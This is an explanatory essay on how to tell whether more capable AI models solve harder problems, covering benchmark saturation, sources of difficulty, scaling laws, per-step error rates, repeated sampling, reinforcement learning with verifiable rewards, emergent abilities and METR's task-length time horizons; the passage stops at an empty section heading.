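# Will more capable AI systems solve substantially harder problems, and how can that be measured?

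## What does it mean to say that AI will solve harder problems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do things people use intelligence to do. The best-known systems today are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, operate a computer. Developers release new versions every few months. Forecasters often say that as these systems grow more capable, they will solve much harder problems and new applications will follow. Capability here means what a system can do given suitable instructions, tools and computation. The most capable general models at any time are called frontier models.

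The claim that AI will solve harder problems can mean at least three things. For a system that fixes software bugs, it may mean that the system's successor will fix more bugs of the kind it already handles, with fewer failures. It may also mean that the successor will fix bugs the present system can't, such as those that span dozens of files and take an engineer a week. Or it may mean that the successor will do a different job, such as working out with a customer what the software should do. Forecasts of new applications often depend on the third meaning, while most test scores provide evidence about the first two.

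### Three readings and their evidence

The claim that AI systems will solve more problems of a familiar kind can be tested by measuring their success rate over repeated attempts at new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Repeated attempts matter because a single success doesn't distinguish a system that solves a problem one time in five from one that solves it every time.

A higher success rate alone doesn't show that a system is solving harder problems, because the system may only be making fewer mistakes on easy ones. Evaluators also have to set a measure of difficulty before the test, independently of how the systems perform, and then examine success at each level. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that a model's average score on a mathematics competition doesn't allow an informed estimate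 of its chances on a single item, even one known to be very easy or very hard. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) offers a better test by pairing ten years of mathematics items from South Korea's university entrance examination with the nationwide error rates of the students who took them. On this test, giving models more computation when answering changed which items they solved as well as how many.

Testing whether a system can solve new kinds of problem requires tasks that nobody had in mind while training or tuning it. It also requires some account of what makes a kind new, which is hard to give. Zhou and colleagues offer a partial one. They score each problem on 18 scales of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of particular subjects and understanding of other minds, and estimate each system's ability on the same scales. In their toy example with four scales, a system with abilities (1, 2,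 4, 2) should fail a problem with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the problem demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. Raising its third ability from 4 to 40 would not help. On this account, a system can improve greatly in one ability without coming closer to solving a problem whose difficulty lies in another.

Nearly all the evidence for any of these readings comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A model usually attempts these tasks inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and the choice of harness affects the result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long pieces of everyday and professional computer work, tested some models in two setups, one that allowed a single action per step and one that allowed several. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the company Anthropic, completed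 about 30% more tasks when allowed several actions, and its successor, Opus 4.8, completed about 11% more. The models themselves were the same in both setups, so a benchmark score describes a model together with its harness.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics. When it appeared in 2020, the best model answered fewer than half the questions correctly. By 2024, frontier models scored within a few points of one another, close to the highest score that errors in the questions allow, and the remaining differences could have been noise. Researchers then write a harder test, but as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading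 It* explains, scores on the new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one. A series of saturated benchmarks is therefore good evidence of progress, but it doesn't reliably show how much harder the newly solved problems are.

### What makes a problem hard

Some problems are hard only because they have many parts. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that an examiner marks as a single exercise, correct only if every sum is correct. A student who gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95^10), even though no sum calls for more skill than any other.

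Specialist knowledge is a different source of difficulty, since one missing theorem can put a short problem out of reach. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) rates problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly competition for school students, on a scale that in practice runs from 0 to 50. He gives the last problem of the 2007 IMO a 50, assuming the contestant has never seen a theorem called the combinatorial Nullstellensatz. The problem may be close to trivial for someone who has.

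A problem can also be hard because it takes an idea that the solver misses, despite knowing everything necessary. A psychology textbook from Macmillan illustrates this with the story of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had to add a run of whole numbers. Adding 1 to 10 in order takes nine additions. Pairing the ends (1 with 10, 2 with 9, and so on) gives five pairs that each add up to 11, so a single multiplication gives the answer, 55.

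A task can also be hard because it is unfamiliar. Multiplying two numbers in base seven uses the same method children learn for base ten, with fewer digits, yet most adults would stumble because they have never practised it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls this property atypicality, meaning how uncommon a task is, or how unlikely it is that the same item has appeared online, in textbooks or in tests. Atypicality matters a great deal for a model trained on much of the internet, since the model may solve a famous puzzle by recall alone.

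The other two sources lie outside the problem as a mathematician would state it. One is an unclear goal. A manager who asks for "a more useful report for the board" has not said what would count as useful, and may not know until they see a draft. Lee notes that in real workplaces people sometimes can't tell which task needs doing, and that goals shift as a project goes on. The other is slow or costly checking. An engineer who designs a hip implant to last twenty years can't quickly find out whether it will.

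Tasks differ in how easily their results can be checked. Someone can check the result of a verifiable task quickly and reliably, for example by running a program's tests or going through a proof. A judgment task, such as choosing a direction for a research group, has no quick, agreed check. Benchmark designers strongly favour verifiable tasks because they have to mark thousands of answers. Second Thoughts quotes the designers of one set of software tasks, who gave every task an algorithmic scoring function and conceded that such a function would be difficult or impossible to define in many real settings. Benchmarks therefore contain many problems that require long work, expert knowledge or ingenuity, but relatively few vague ones. Lee expects the gap between the capabilities people can measure and those they care about to widen as tasks get longer.

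### Two problems from one examination

To say that AI is solving harder problems, we need a way to measure difficulty. Researchers mostly use one of three measures: the time a skilled person needs, the share of people who succeed, or an expert's rating. These can disagree badly, as two problems from the 2017 International Mathematical Olympiad show.

According to IMO Register's *UK IMO team leader's report*, contestants at the 2017 International Mathematical Olympiad had four and a half hours to solve three problems, each marked out of 7. Problem 2 asked for every function that satisfies a short equation. In problem 3, as worded in AoPS Wiki's *2017 IMO Problems/Problem 3*, a hunter chases an invisible rabbit using an unreliable tracking device. The average score was 2.304 on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3. By success rate, problem 2 was difficult, but problem 3 was one of the hardest in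 the contest's history.

Chen rates problems 2 and 3 the same, at 40. Several of his students have told him that problem 3 should be rated 35, which would make it the easier of the two. Problem 3 also seems to take less time, although nobody timed contestants problem by problem. Even those who solved problem 2 spent hours on it. Chen solved problem 3 without paper while at a shopping mall, and many students have solved it outright when he gave it to them on its own.

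Chen thinks contestants reached problem 3 with little time left, found it frightening, and went back to problem 2. He also says the marking widened the gap in scores, because examiners gave many contestants four or five points on problem 2 for almost no solution, while problem 3 was close to all or nothing. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, but even if some details are wrong, a success rate depends on who sat the test, how long they had, what else was on the paper and how the examiners awarded partial credit. An expert's rating depends on what the expert assumes candidates have studied. If difficulty is measured by solving time, a tedious calculation can rank above a short puzzle that hardly anyone solves.

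### Hard for people, hard for machines

All three measures compare AI with people, and the history of AI gives good reason to be wary of that comparison. In a 1958 paper, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. The inference was natural, because a person who plays chess very well has usually shown memory, patience and an ability to plan, and can use them elsewhere.

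IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but its win led to very little progress on other tasks. The machine examined huge numbers of positions on hardware that IBM had built for chess, a game with completely specified rules. That equipment didn't help with reading an X-ray or drafting a contract. The win was a major advance on the second reading of the claim (a much harder problem of a known kind) but almost none on the third. *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (Newell, 1983) had already described the field as taking up one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements, so that game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis each formed a separate strand.

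The roboticist Hans Moravec generalized the mismatch in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers reach adult level fairly easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that human brains inherit a billion years of experience in sensing and moving, which makes those skills feel effortless, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard only because people are still bad at it.

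The paradox has since become a rule of thumb that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image. Many others are too hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers leave out both groups because they find them uninteresting, so the remaining tasks are bound to show an inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI. Narayanan adds that recognising objects in images was a standard example of a task too hard for computers until about 2012, when hardware became fast enough for methods largely worked out in the 1980s.

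His argument is a reason to reject the inverse rule, but it doesn't make human difficulty a reliable guide to what is hard for models. Nobody knows how to draw a fair sample from all possible tasks, so researchers can't report an overall relation between human and model difficulty. They can compare people and models within one sort of task, where they tend to find a loose positive relation with some large exceptions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the items that more people got right. Yet the strongest model solved most of the 43 items that people missed in all three judgments, and a manual inspection found no single reason. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite kind of exception. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but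 the models missed them over 92% of the time, although the words were plainly in their vocabulary.

In computer work, too, the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model, and the cause is easier to see. *OSWorld 2.0* compares the time a skilled person would need for each task with the average partial credit that five models earned on it. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the models, but so were 44% of the tasks that would take under half an hour. Only 11% of those shorter tasks were easy for the models, though *OSWorld 2.0* describes its cut-offs as illustrative. A person closes a moving pop-up window without thinking, while a model that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found the same weakness in exercises that test it more directly, such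 as counting the separate regions of a picture, which people got almost entirely right and frontier models mostly failed. By contrast, *OS-Omni* (2026) notes that people may be slow at repetitive data entry, while software agents can be efficient at it when the screen is simple and the goal explicit.

Models seem to encode some information about what people find hard. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple linear formulas to predict a problem's difficulty from the internal activity of 60 models. For competition mathematics, the predictions correlated with human difficulty labels at about 0.88, but much more weakly with difficulty as measured by models' own results. Even with this information present, a model may still solve a complex problem and then fail a simpler one.

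Which tasks are hard also varies from model to model. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar software. The task scores of the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Difficulty labels that people assign in advance can also be wrong. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026), a test of network administration, capable models routinely solved two of the three tasks labelled "hard", while weaker models made mistakes on simple comparisons labelled "easy". *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) forecasts a task's difficulty before any model attempts it, then examines the cases where the forecast was wrong. A task that proves much harder than forecast may be impossible as written or have a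 faulty marking program, while one that proves much easier may be familiar to the model.

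## Why would more training and computation bring harder problems within reach?

Four mechanisms could bring harder problems within a model's reach. Larger training runs make it better at predicting text. Making fewer mistakes per step lets it finish longer tasks. More computation while answering lets it reason for longer or try again, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Researchers have documented all four, but they still disagree about how much each one lets a model solve new problems and how much it only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

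### Better prediction

During pretraining, the first large stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is usually measured as the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69.

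Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss falls as a power law in the computation C used to train it: L(C) = (C₀/C)^α, where C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data and α is about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cut the loss by about 11%. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers could train a few models with little computation and estimate the loss of one trained with much more.

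Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the size of the model from the amount of text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that a developer with a fixed budget should increase N and D at about the same rate, and that the largest models of the time had been trained on too little text. The paper tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about four times as much text as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Training each model took about the same amount of computation, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

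Developers usually keep the loss of their best models secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's base models, which are models as they stand after pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed snapshot of company code held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column of the table below converts each figure into the geometric mean probability that the model gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

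| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | First major results on open mathematics problems |

The figure barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards, as the commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI credits the drop mostly to long-running research and investment in computation, and less to AI helping with the research.

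Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the series corrects for this. Comparisons are more reliable when the tokenizer and test material are the same. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

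Even if every figure is right, a lower loss doesn't show which problems have become solvable. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a proof or a program are routine. Suppose a thousand-token proof depends on one unexpected token, to which the old model gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the new model gives 1 in 2. The new model is 500 times as likely to produce that token, but its average loss on the proof falls by only 0.006 (ln 500, divided by 1,000). The gap in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 0.08. A model could also lower its loss by 0.006 by predicting variable names slightly better, which wouldn't make it any more likely to find the proof.

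Abilities can also grow while the loss stays flat. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, doesn't lower the model's perplexity but greatly increases what it can do. OpenAI introduced its reasoning models during the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and thezvi infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after the base model was finished. Low perplexity also doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate, a point PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Google DeepMind researchers.

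Pachocki writes that it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity, though the table might suggest otherwise. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Nearly everything about these models improved between 2022 and 2026, so falling loss would coincide with better mathematics whether or not one caused the other. The loss curves are good evidence that larger training runs keep improving something general, but explaining how that would bring a particular hard problem within reach requires looking at how models fail.

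### Fewer mistakes per step

Some problems are hard mainly because they are long, like the ten additions that an examiner marks as one exercise. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. Then the chance of finishing is

success = p × p × ... × p = p^n

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. This falls to one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps at 99% per step, about 693 at 99.9%, and about 6,931 at 99.99%. If the task must succeed 80% of the time, the limit at 99% per step is about 22 steps.

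When errors are rare, halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can finish. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles that length, and raising it from 99.5% to 99.75% doubles it again. On a test of single steps, these gains are only half a percentage point and a quarter of a point, so progress seems to be slowing even though task length keeps doubling. The half-life model of task success relies on the same arithmetic, because it assumes that each equal stretch of a task carries the same risk of failure.

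Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry out tasks whose only difficulty is their length. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. It didn't need to plan, because each turn's words determined the next step, and it didn't need outside knowledge, because it had the dictionary.

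Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer directly, without written reasoning, their success rate fell quickly over later turns. Even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, so a single-step test would have missed most of the benefit of size.

The models also did worse than p^n predicts when p is their accuracy on the first step. A model with constant step accuracy would fall to 50% by turn 15 if it got about 95.5% of steps right, and Qwen3-32B started well above that. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models' earlier mistakes were causing new ones. To test this, they rewrote the conversation record to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the more new errors the model made.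 Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

One plausible explanation for why earlier errors lead to more errors is that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text will follow a page of wrong sums with another wrong sum. Models that reason before they answer didn't have this weakness. At turn 100, the Qwen3 versions trained to reason first were as accurate after a record full of wrong answers as after one with no errors. Deleting the earlier turns helped the models that don't reason first.

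In a last experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the p^n formula, the 18-fold difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corresponds to per-step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.81%, a gap that would show up on hardly any ordinary exam.

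These models date from 2025, and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where the steps vary and several plans may lead to the goal. Their measure also counts a task as failed after one mistake, but a programmer can run the code, see the error and fix it. Self-correction can matter as much as accuracy. If a model errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 693.

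Lower error rates bring long problems within reach only if the model can already do every step. If it can never do one of them, p for that step is zero, and so is the whole product in the formula, however reliable the model is on the other steps. Lower error rates therefore don't help when a problem requires a theorem or a new idea that the model can't supply.

### More computation for each problem

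A model can spend extra inference-time computation, the computation it uses after training, on longer reasoning or on more attempts. Attempts are easier to analyse. If each one succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. This calculation applies to a single problem and can mislead when the 5% is an average over many. A model that scores 5% on a test might have a 5% chance on every question, or it might always solve one question in twenty and never solve the rest. In the second case, 50 attempts at each question would leave its score at 5%.

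*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that real problem sets behave more like the first case. An open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real bugs in open-source software with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising over thousands of attempts, along a fairly regular curve.

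But the fifty attempts in the earlier example contain, on average, 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones. Someone who picks one at random is right 5% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. A perfect checker would find a right answer whenever the fifty include one, which is 92% of the time, but an imperfect checker helps much less. If it accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, it will accept about 2.5 right answers and 4.75 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about a third of the time. More attempts don't raise that fraction, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

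Brown and colleagues could check fixes for the software faults by running each program's tests, but they had no such check on the reasoning in math word problems. With 10,000 attempts at each math problem, the models they tried produced at least one correct answer to over 95% of the problems. But when the final answer was the most common one or another model's choice, accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. Taking the most common answer fails on most of the hardest problems because the correct answer usually isn't the most common one.

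Longer reasoning may raise p itself, which repetition can't do. In the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues found that large models answering directly couldn't add more than about six numbers in one go. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, passed 100. Majority voting over parallel answers helped only a little, as one would expect, because each step of a sum needs the result of the one before. Written reasoning lets a model record the running total between steps, which sampling more direct answers doesn't.

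Extra computation therefore helps most on verifiable tasks, where a program can discard the failures, and on tasks that break into steps a model can write down. For a judgment task such as choosing a research direction, a model can generate fifty proposals, but a person still has to read them all.

### Practice with automatic marking

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

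A common version called GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group by subtracting the group's average mark from the attempt's mark and dividing by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every mark equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a success in a group of eight less than 1% of the time. The method works well on problems that the model sometimes solves, which raises the question of whether it can take a model beyond them.

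Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning, as then practised, does not increase a model's reasoning capacity. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens and hundreds, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

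Over the course of one model's training, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could.

Because a model that guesses often enough can reach the right number by luck, Yue and colleagues read through the working for the hardest school-level problems that each model had answered correctly. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. Luck is also a poor explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. They argue that reinforcement learning makes a model produce its good solutions more often but lose some of its rarer ones. Distillation, which trains a small model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did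 widen the range of problems the small model could solve.

Later in 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues reported the opposite in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider variety of tasks, and took steps to keep its answers varied. The trained model beat its base model over a wide range of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. It also solved some kinds of problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. They partly attributed the earlier negative results to researchers stopping training too soon.

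Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest why the length of training might matter. They show that the expected update to a token is proportional to the probability the model already gives it. Early in training, the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so the good ones among them become more likely, while a better but rare token hardly changes or even becomes less likely. Once the likely tokens are close to their maximum probability, they have little room left to grow. If the model then samples the rare token and it earns a higher reward than average, its probability rises at their expense. On this account, Yue and colleagues studied the first stage and Liu and colleagues the second. The derivation is for a choice of a single token, and it relies on the model sampling the rare token at all.

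The difficulty of the practice problems seems to matter too. In most of this research, nobody knows exactly what the commercial base model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models of 100 million parameters from scratch. The training data was artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

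For problems of 2 to 10 operations, the training raised success with one attempt but not with 128, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the models practiced on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, they solved more problems within 128 attempts, including problems of 15 to 20 operations that the base model had almost never solved. Practice that was much too easy or much too hard brought little or no such gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the process, because problems that were out of reach move to the edge of the model's ability as it improves.

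In the same experiments, the success of reinforcement learning depended heavily on pretraining. When the researchers put the problems in an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text. At 1%, it succeeded even on the longest problems, although the pretraining text included only the simplest problems in that setting.

Mazes provide a particularly clear case of reinforcement learning taking a model past its old limit. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested whether a model that handles both pictures and text could find routes through them. Before reinforcement learning, the model almost never succeeded on routes of more than two steps, and it never solved those with at least five steps and two turns in up to 512 attempts. Afterwards, it could handle about six steps and solved roughly 10% of the mazes with two turns,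 but it still failed on routes of eight steps or more.

Training can bring a harder problem within reach without teaching a model any new skills, because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a problem needs ten different skills, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, and would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it once, so the problem may look impossible. If training raises each skill to 90%, the model will solve it about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that reinforcement learning improves a model at simple sub-tasks until it can complete chains of them that it couldn't before.

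*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reviews the evidence on whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can teach a model a wholly new elementary skill, and calls the answer unclear. It also cites theoretical work in which, in many cases, RLVR succeeds only if the base model already has a reasonable probability of giving good answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by arranging the practice problems in a sequence. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) supports the sceptics on one point, finding that the training changed which outputs a model favours but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

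Most of these experiments used small open models, and frontier developers train far larger ones for longer, so the results are only a rough guide to frontier models. Much like Yue and colleagues, Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as a way of drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. Even if this is right, reinforcement learning still matters, because a user who asks once and can't check the answer gets little from a base model that is right once in 256 attempts.

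### Why gains can look sudden

Models sometimes seem to acquire an ability suddenly, which is odd if all these quantities improve gradually. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

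Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the accuracy per token is p, the score is p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Score if all ten tokens must be right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
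| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though nothing inside the model has changed abruptly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under only two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

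The argument that all-or-nothing marking makes gradual improvement look sudden works well against the idea that models change abruptly inside, but less well against the idea that their usefulness does. People who need an answer often need all of it to be correct, since an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong and a proof with one false step isn't a proof.

There is also some evidence that thresholds remain when scoring gives partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even with partial-credit scoring.

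OpenAI's figures revived the dispute. Pachocki calls the recent abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emergent, and says solutions to long-standing questions came one after another once the company switched to the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76. By Schaeffer's arithmetic, a small gain in accuracy per step could produce such a burst. If a proof takes 200 steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes less than 2% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes about 37% of the time. A new ability to find the crucial idea would produce the same pattern, and a loss averaged over company code can't distinguish between the two explanations.

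Scoring with partial credit might have given some warning that the ability was developing. For a sum, an evaluator can count the correct digits and see improvement before the system gets the whole answer right. Evaluators can't reliably give partial credit for a failed attempt at an open problem, because there is no known answer to compare it with, so the first clear sign of the ability is a solution.

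## How long a task can AI systems complete?

A small gain in accuracy per step can double the length of the tasks a model can complete, so measuring task length can reveal progress that a test of short questions would miss. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. For each model, it reports a time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

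A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as meaning that the model can work by itself for two hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

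### From task times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all, because no single benchmark had questions easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, as Second Thoughts points out. The easiest set has 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each of which takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, supplies most of the tasks that take a person between a minute and 16 hours. The third, RE-Bench, contains research engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark all 170.

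METR then hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them doing the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4)). Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to do the task during quality checks.

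Each model attempts each task six times, inside a harness that METR has tuned on a separate, smaller set of tasks. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success P to the task's human time t:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the right, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by β, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

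Suppose a model produces these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 hour | 73% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 hours | 27% | 0.37 | −1.0 |

The log-odds fall by 1 each time the tasks get four times as long, which is two doublings, so β is 0.5. The 50% horizon is 4 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.5 ≈ 2.8 doublings below 4 hours, or about 35 minutes. Real results don't fall on a straight line like this, so METR's software finds the values of h and β that best fit the observed successes and failures, then repeats the fit on random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval.

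### Doubling times from 2025 to 2026

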